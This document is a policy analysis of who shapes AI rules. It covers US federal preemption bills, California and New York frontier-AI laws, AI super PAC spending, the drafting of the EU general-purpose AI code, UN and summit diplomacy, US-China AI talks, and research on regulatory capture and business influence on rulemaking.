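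The two proposals differ on who can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary issue an order and defend it afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington first, and no other agency could suspend a model. Requiring a judge's approval would protect the company from another sudden block like the one in June, but it would also delay action against a dangerous model that was already running.

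Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. On 30 November, however, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic may have changed its position, or it may count those three subjects among the exceptions. It could clarify this by publishing a current version of the bill.

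### Who gains from moving the decision to Washington?

A federal floor sets a minimum, while a ceiling stops states from asking for more. For example, the deadline for reporting a serious incident is generally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If Congress set a ten-day floor, California's deadline would shorten and New York's would stay at 72 hours. A ten-day ceiling would give companies an extra week in New York.

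A federal ceiling gives companies one set of rules and one legislature to lobby. Companies also gain from deadlock, because it takes 60 senators to tighten a federal law and a weak ceiling could last for years while the technology changed. OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic has supported state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the June draft.

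Unions and consumer groups have more to gain from keeping the decision in the states, because a campaign that fails in Congress can still succeed in the California or New York legislature. Democrats will also hold 30 governorships after November's elections. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, called it unacceptable to restrict what states can do, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation described state lawmakers as a "backstop" while Congress stalls (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

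Supporters of a national rule have a fair democratic argument as well as a commercial one. Developers sell much the same model everywhere, so in practice the strictest large state can set the rule for the whole country, even though a voter in Texas cannot remove a legislator in California. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, argues on practical grounds that a patchwork of 50 laws would help China. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, replies that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws.

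Under the July bill, states would lose the power to write their own laws in these areas. In return, their attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and to enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This would be worth a good deal to a state with no frontier AI law of its own, and less to New York, which has already written one.

Congress has been unwilling to block state AI laws without a federal replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump tried to curb these laws through an executive order, telling agencies to challenge them and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) describe opposition to the order from governors and legislators in both parties in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.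 In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome.

Congress now looks unlikely to bar states from setting stricter AI rules than federal ones before 2029, since most Democratic proposals would let states go further. But Democrats could accept some limits on states in exchange for the Republican votes they need to pass anything. Overriding some state laws is one of the few things they can offer that the industry and many Republicans both want. On 4 December the AP reported that lawmakers still had not agreed.

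### Would a new Senate committee help?

Democrats also have not agreed on who in the Senate should lead the work. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee in November, after similar requests by Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján in September. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a joint committee with the House, but he lost the party's leadership election on 1 December to Schumer, who has not taken a position on the question.

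A Senate select committee on AI is attractive because AI touches banking, defence, labour and commerce at once. Luján argued that temporary working groups can't replace a body that builds expertise (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The existing committee chairs have the most to lose. Ted Cruz, who now chairs the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from it and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In the House, some incoming chairs are reportedly lobbying against a similar panel.

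Luján and Van Hollen both said their proposed committees would complement the existing ones. That would make a new committee easier to create but less useful. It could question companies in public and recommend a bill, but the chairs of the existing committees could then ignore it. The new committee would matter most if Schumer promised a vote on its recommendations.

A bill can also specify by law who sits on a panel. The Economy of the Future Commission Act, from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, would give members of Congress ten seats on an AI workforce commission. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* reports that the outside members would be experts in AI technology, education, retraining and tax. That list does not include workers, whose jobs the commission would study.

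### California drops audits, then returns to them

California's debate began with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, who has just won a seat in Congress. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. Anthropic asked for changes in July, and Wiener accepted several in August. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their use was.

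Newsom then sought advice from a small group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report in June. It recommended greater transparency, incident reporting, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers.

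Wiener used the report to expand SB 53. His July 2025 text required outside audits from 2030, but in September, shortly before the final votes, legislators removed this requirement and added the $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later, and Newsom signed it. The bill's published versions show what was deleted, but not who requested the deletion. The experts are unlikely to have requested it, since they favoured outside checks, whereas technology companies had fought compulsory audits in earlier bills.

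In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills on independent oversight of AI. SB 813 builds on Fathom's idea of independent verifiers. Its 2025 version would have given developers certified by a private body some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct. In September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, the Associated Press reported.

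A developer may welcome an auditor that it can choose, or one whose approval helps it in court, so the companies' support for outside checks doesn't necessarily mean that the checks have become stricter. To judge how strict they are, legislators can ask whether an auditor may report to the state without the company's permission, and whether the state can replace an auditor that is too lenient.

### New York rewrites its law after the vote

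New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for months before she signed it that December, after legislative leaders promised to pass agreed amendments. New York governors often sign bills on this condition. Most of Hochul's changes brought the law closer to SB 53, which Newsom had signed in the meantime.

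| Bill | Earlier text | Later text | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | New state division for frontier models; safety certificates under penalty of perjury; lawsuits possible before any harm | Board within an existing agency; no perjury; fewer lawsuits before harm | Anthropic asked for several of these changes |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Outside audits from 2030 | No audits; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Not shown in the bill's versions |
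| New York RAISE Act (2025–26) | No release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines up to $10 million, then $30 million | No such ban; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million; new office in the financial regulator | Hochul, under pressure from the industry |

The ban was the part of the RAISE Act closest to a slowdown, because it could have forced a company to hold back a finished model. Hochul's amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans. But it keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and the new office gives the state permanent staff to read them.

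Both chambers had voted in public for the stricter text. The governor and a few leaders then agreed on the weaker one in private, much as officials and executives did at the White House. Unlike the White House talks, New York's left two texts that New Yorkers can compare line by line.

Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315, the kind of duty that California had deleted. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override the frontier laws of Illinois, California and New York and apply a yearly federal audit. Californians and New Yorkers would gain an audit that their states' frontier laws don't require. Illinois would still have an audit but could no longer make it stricter.

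### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write these laws. They mostly used super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future had received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to federal records reviewed for Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The group opposes AI laws that differ from state to state. Public First Action, which favours more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that the groups are independent of them.

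Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the spending through Federal Election Commission filings. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the figures, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent 42 per cent of this, $21.3 million, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. He lost the Democratic primary for a New York seat in June.

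The filings can't show whether the money beat him, because both sides spent on the race and nobody knows how he would have done without that spending. Results from other races show that comparing spending with outcomes can mislead. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), based on filings to 13 November, found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 general-election races, or 69 per cent. Yet only 44 per cent of the $3.2 billion spent in such races backed winners. One large Republican group put 3 per cent of its money behind winners and one large Democratic group put 100 per cent, mainly because voters had swung to the Democrats.

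Groups can also improve their record by backing favourites. If ten candidates each have a 90 per cent chance of winning, a group that backs all ten can expect nine victories even if its advertisements persuade nobody. Leading the Future's choices included Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both front-runners according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

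It also supported Obernolte in his primary on 2 June, two days before he published the draft that would have frozen some state laws. The timing looks suspicious, but it is weak evidence that the support influenced the draft. The group said it was rewarding "proven legislative champions", so it may have backed him for a position he already held. His bill would also impose audits and heavy fines on the companies the donors have invested in.

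The money may still have influenced legislators who never received any. A state politician who saw millions of dollars spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and no filing would show that decision. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that outside spending affects who runs and what they support in office. Bores, however, said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

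By late October the groups had become more cautious, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. At its last report, Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash, which it can use in later elections or keep as a warning to legislators. The filings are also unclear about some of its spending, because the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

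## How talks outside Washington are composed

Talks on AI rules outside Washington vary greatly in size. About 1,000 participants helped shape the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while two officials lead the AI dialogue between the United States and China. The EU process offers the best chance to see how who takes part affects a text, because the drafters published several versions of the code while companies and campaigners argued over it.

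### Who wrote the EU's code of practice

The European Commission appointed 13 outside experts to write the code, which helps companies meet their duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024. According to Euronews (2025), the experts began in September 2024 and took feedback from about 1,000 participants in plenary sessions and workshops.

The 13 experts led four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, chaired the group on technical measures against risk. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Most of the experts were academics, and none worked for a company whose models the code would cover.

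AI companies did not draft the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but they could weaken it by refusing to sign. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which EU member states sit, had the final say. They later confirmed that the code was adequate, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Separate workshops for the companies

The most detailed account of the process is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and many of their sources are unnamed. They report that nearly 400 organisations were approved to take part, and that just over 30 companies, about half of them American, were listed for separate workshops with the chairs.

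The other 350 or so organisations attended working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand and voted for one another's. The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge, normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not post comments or unmute themselves during meetings, but they could apply in advance for a speaking slot. The deadline to apply sometimes passed before they had seen the document. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the process.

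The companies had complaints too. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that civil society members led the working groups and that the code was too prescriptive. Google was right about the numbers, but a company that can question a chair directly needs fewer allies than a campaign group that must win a vote to have its question read out.

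Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and a participant from the rights group Article 19 said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. The European Writers' Council, which represents rights holders, asked for a full list of participants and never received one, so its secretary general copied names from the screen and looked them up to find allies. The council also complained to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, about a "rushed procedure".

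The Commission said in 2024 that model providers would have dedicated workshops, because the code was mainly addressed to them, and that every participant would receive the minutes. The workshops are reasonable, since drafters need to know what a measure would involve inside a company. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. But participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes, so other groups could not respond to the companies' arguments. The Commission did not reply to the investigators before they published.

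The investigators also questioned the role of the consultants who helped run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, the firm that Anthropic is now paying to evaluate it. Insiders said the drafters received summaries of written comments from the consultants, which gave the consultants some influence over what the drafters noticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two groups took their concerns in June 2025 to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

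### What changed between the drafts

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. These are the main changes on the disputed points:

| Subject | First or second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Providers must assess it | Optional | Not on the compulsory list, but providers must look for other systemic risks |
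| Outside evaluation | Independent experts assess models where appropriate | Compulsory before release, unless the model is considered safe enough | Compulsory before release, unless a similar model has proved safe or no qualified evaluator is available |
| Datasets bought from others | Providers must check them for copyright problems | Reasonable efforts to obtain information | No such measure |
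| Output that infringes copyright | Providers must prohibit infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |

Companies probably influenced the change to the provision on discrimination. Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical words, for it to become optional, and the third draft made it so. But the drafters could also have reached that decision without being lobbied. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, they argued that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, so the businesses that build products on it should answer for violations of human rights.

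Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, who had no formal part in the drafting, then objected, telling Virkkunen of their "great concern". The final code partly addressed this by requiring providers to also list other risks that could be systemic, considering fundamental rights among other things. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, said lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that "model providers obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

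The requirement for outside evaluation, by contrast, became firmer, even though companies resisted it and had an argument in the AI Act's preamble, which allows internal testing as an alternative. This is the clearest sign that it mattered who did the drafting, because the experts kept a rule that the companies disliked and the Act did not plainly demand. But the companies may also have used their influence mainly on copyright. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was nothing compared with its resistance on copyright.

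The first draft of the code treated the use of models to automate AI research as a systemic risk in its own right. The final code treats it as one of several capabilities that can contribute to other risks. This change is directly relevant to the dispute over a slowdown, because signatories must consider the capability when assessing, for example, the risk of losing control of a model, but do not have to assess whether research is going too fast. It is not clear who asked for the change.

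The drafters also simplified the code, though it is hard to say which side this helped. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the third draft had 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk, and dropped the performance indicators. The final code has 12 commitments, but several combine earlier ones.

Pressure from outside the drafting process could explain much of the softening. The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code, and the Commission had made competitiveness a priority. In February 2025, a month before the weakened third draft appeared, Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Even with the same participants, the drafters might have conceded less if the Commission had been less worried about growth.

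Meta refused to sign the code despite the concessions, saying it went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code.

### Who delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties?

The Act also sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect a few days earlier delayed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The delays do not affect the separate duties for general-purpose models.

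Much of the pressure to delay the EU's AI Act came from European companies and governments. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025. The next month, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. France and Germany backed a 12-month delay that November, and the Commission proposed a delay the next day. More than 100 civil-society groups opposed the wider deregulation package that included it, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments approved the delay in 2026.

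The companies were therefore asking for something that powerful governments also wanted, and elected politicians made the decision. Some delay was also attractive even to officials who supported the rules, because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show that they complied. Late standards don't fully explain the choice, however, because the Act lets the Commission write temporary specifications in that case.

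### The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments discuss policy with companies, scientists and civil society.

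The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call, the Secretary-General proposes a list of candidates balanced by region and gender, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China can therefore each supply at most 5 per cent of the members, despite their dominance in AI computing. The panel is supposed to write reports that inform policy without recommending any, and it cannot make companies hand over data.

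All UN member states may attend the Global Dialogue, and small countries have the same right to speak as superpowers. The founding resolution scheduled the first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion. States do not vote on a binding text, and the summary imposes no obligations on frontier companies.

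The United States let the founding resolution pass but has since opposed this approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a more recent statement by Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

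Membership rules explain the panel's geographical breadth better than its weakness. The resolution had to satisfy nearly every government to pass by consensus, which favoured modest powers. But the General Assembly can generally only make recommendations to states, so a 40-member panel made up only of Americans could not have imposed a waiting period either.

### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

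On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council and warned that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can adopt decisions that bind all UN members. A substantive decision needs votes from nine of its 15 members and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China.

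The two executives could only supply information, since they had no vote and a briefing does not bind the Council. But the invitation mattered because it let them describe the danger and the remedy to governments that regulate their companies. The Council's earlier witnesses on AI were more varied. In 2023 it heard Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2024 it heard the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic, and in 2025 it heard Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford University.

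None of these witnesses could have overcome an American veto of a binding slowdown. The choice of speakers probably has more effect on which risks diplomats worry about than on what the Council decides.

### Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi

Since 2023, governments have also met at a series of AI summits, where the host decides whom to invite and what to discuss.

| Summit | Who attended | Main outcome | United States |
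|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A small group of governments, AI companies and researchers | 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Delegations from over 100 countries, and a public exhibition with hundreds of thousands of visitors | 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on sharing AI's benefits | Endorsed |

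Britain kept the guest list for the Bletchley summit short and the subject narrow. More than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals complained beforehand that Britain had left out the people AI would affect most. The summit nonetheless produced the most specific results on frontier AI. China and the United States signed the same warning that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several companies agreed that governments could test their models before release, and Bengio began work on an international report on AI safety.

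The Paris summit's agenda widened to jobs, culture and the environment, and safety got less attention. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Vice President Vance used it to attack excessive regulation. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, in Britain's case partly because it thought the statement didn't address national security enough. The New Delhi summit was the first in a developing country and had the highest attendance. Its declaration relies on voluntary cooperation, and leading companies promised to share anonymous data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

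The summits cannot show whether longer guest lists or different agendas weakened safety commitments, because the host chooses both together. The number of participants does not explain the American refusal to sign at Paris, since the United States endorsed the declaration at the larger New Delhi summit a year later. The change from Biden to Trump explains more of the difference between Bletchley and Paris. Trump's officials could accept the New Delhi declaration because it demanded little. Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI at that summit.

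The British government has since returned to a smaller format. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* on 14 September 2026 that King Charles III was expected to bring together British officials and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia to discuss principles for responsible development. Such talks do not guarantee the government access to the companies' models; Anthropic had just decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

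### Who speaks for the United States and China?

The dialogue between the US and Chinese governments grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, reports that both governments feared terrorists and criminals would misuse AI. The first round took place in the United States in September. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News.

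Bessent and He are also the lead trade negotiators. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the AI talks were part of the eighth round of trade consultations. They were the first AI talks within that framework, but Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese diplomats in Geneva in May 2024. Security and foreign-policy officials led the Geneva talks, and no second round followed.

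Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue at their Washington summit, which ended on 25 September. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

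The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. He did not mention limits on the pace of development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Whether the channel works depends on those details. If OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its own agents had done, a hotline between governments could only have passed on the news late.

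### Did the November round take place?

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House statement that the second round of talks was due by November. United Daily News reported that the governments had settled on 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still expected the talks that month, and argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they should turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. As of 4 December, there was no public confirmation that the round had taken place or been cancelled. United Daily News also gave a looser deadline of the fourth quarter, which would allow a meeting until the end of December.

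Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, with Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, beside Trump. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, and Washington had not yet published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in writing in November 2024, that people rather than AI would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. An unwritten understanding is easier to reach, but neither government can hold the other to exact wording, and other countries can't tell what counts as a major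 operation.

### What two countries can and cannot settle

Talks between only the United States and China have two advantages. The two countries hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, and most frontier developers are subject to one government or the other. Two parties can also agree more easily than many. If each party independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing a text, two parties would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, but 28 parties would all accept it only 5 per cent of the time. Twenty-eight countries did sign at Bletchley, but Britain secured their agreement by asking very little of them.

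The countries left out have no way to raise their own concerns. If an AI agent attacked hospitals in Brazil, the channel as described would let the United States warn China but would not require either to warn Brazil. Other governments might also have to accept a testing standard that suits American and Chinese developers. They could still refuse to let a model into their markets, but only after the United States and China had settled the terms.

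Trade officials may have helped make the dialogue possible, because they already met regularly and had something to exchange. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the countries' new Board of Trade had met on 13 November, and quotes a consultant who considered farm trade much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Negotiators who need a result may therefore settle farm trade and postpone the rest. The format also makes it easier for a dispute over chips to delay safety talks.

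On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. On 3 December Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive, told a congressional hearing that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. The next day Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026). Beijing has proposed its own export controls, on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking.

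If the November round slipped, the chip dispute is at least as likely a reason as the choice of negotiators. Trump does not want limits on AI development, and China has shown no sign of accepting them while the United States restricts its access to chips. This explains their absence from the agenda more simply than the job titles of Bessent and He do. Including scientists in the talks could make the exchange on testing more useful, but they would still need instructions from two leaders who both want to win.

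## Does the composition of talks change the rules?

Rules often resemble what the people who negotiated them wanted. The participants may have changed the rules, or the government may have invited people who already agreed with it, in which case the talks made little difference.

### Influence or agreement?

Suppose one government plans a 20-day wait before a company may use a new AI model for research, consults only AI companies, and settles on 14 days. Another plans 60 days, consults companies, unions and scientists, and settles on 57. The final rules differ by 43 days, but the plans already differed by 40, so the choice of participants seems to explain only three days of the gap. This comparison can still mislead, because a government that expects companies to object may weaken its plan before the talks begin.

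The most useful evidence is a draft from before the talks, together with dated requests from the participants. If a company asks for a change that the drafters had not planned and the next draft includes it, the company probably had an effect, especially if the new text copies the wording of the request. Cases where a government replaces the participants but keeps its own aims are also useful, because those aims cannot then explain a change in the rule. Choosing participants at random for many similar negotiations would give even better evidence, but governments rarely make rules that way.

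Lobbyists can also change a result without changing anyone's mind. In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, the political scientists Hall and Miler describe lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who challenge an agency's decisions. A legislator who dislikes a decision may lack the time and staff to contest it, and a lobbyist can do the work for free. So even if a company and a senator agreed from the start, the company's help may be the reason the senator acted.

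### A test for regulatory capture

People often claim that an industry has captured its regulator, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out what such a claim should prove. The person making it must:

- say what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
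- show that the industry meant to cause this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Companies profiting from a rule doesn't prove regulatory capture, since a rule can help them by accident or while also serving the public. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 advised a railway president against trying to abolish the federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it aged. His letter shows that one lawyer predicted capture, not that it happened, though scholars have quoted it as evidence of capture ever since.

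Historians who checked another famous example of improper industry influence found that the evidence didn't support it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report essentially no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

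Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less valuable but still worth having, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the rule. Suppose a testing rule brings benefits of 100 and costs 40. If companies' influence reduces its value by 30, the public still gains 30, so the capture is weak. If their influence reduces it by 70, the public loses 10, so the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Proof that AI companies had weakened a law would therefore be a reason to fix it, but not necessarily to repeal it.

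Groups other than AI companies could also try to bend AI rules to protect their own incomes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists educators, lawyers, and health care, finance and media companies among the groups whose economic interests AI may threaten. Inviting more groups makes it harder for AI companies to dominate the talks, but it doesn't guarantee that the result serves the public.

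### Do business comments change American rules?

US agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite written comments, which they must consider before issuing the final version. Most lobbying leaves less evidence than this process, which produces two versions of the rule and a record of who asked for what.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason and Susan Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules and comments from others did not. Business also had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. This is some of the best evidence that who takes part matters. However, a typical rule in the sample drew only about 50 comments, so the result may not apply to a dispute over AI that attracts wide attention. Businesses may also have sent more useful information, in which case agencies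 could have followed their advice without neglecting the public.

Attention from Congress seems to reduce the influence of interest groups, but attention from the president does not. This finding comes from Susan Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments from such groups.

The closest parallel to the White House talks of 2026 comes from the president's budget office, which reviews important rules after agencies have drafted them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. They used a selection model, a statistical method that tries to correct for a non-random sample. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did. The study shows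 an association, and the office may have already wanted some of the changes.

An agency can also discuss a comment at length without acting on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-funded groups, apparently to prepare for lawsuits.

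Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations. Businesses sent the most comments, but in comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil-society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. These results count against the idea that AI companies win by overwhelming agencies with technical studies, at least in written comments.

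The study measured what people sent but didn't track how agencies used it. It also left out 10,452 very short comments, four fifths of them from individuals, so we can learn little from it about ordinary people's contributions. A company that can phone a senior official also has less need to cite its sources in public.

Groups other than businesses can still influence the rules. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies respond more to comments from coalitions of varied organisations. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that the interest groups policy historians credit with significant changes are often advocacy groups, although businesses have far more lobbyists. This may be because businesses do best on routine details, while campaigns do best when the public is watching. But historians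 may also notice a successful campaign more easily than a company that quietly stopped a law.

### Do negotiated rules bring fewer lawsuits?

Since the 1980s, some US agencies have used negotiated rulemaking to try to settle disputes before proposing a rule. The agency forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizens' groups and officials to try to agree on the rule's text. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

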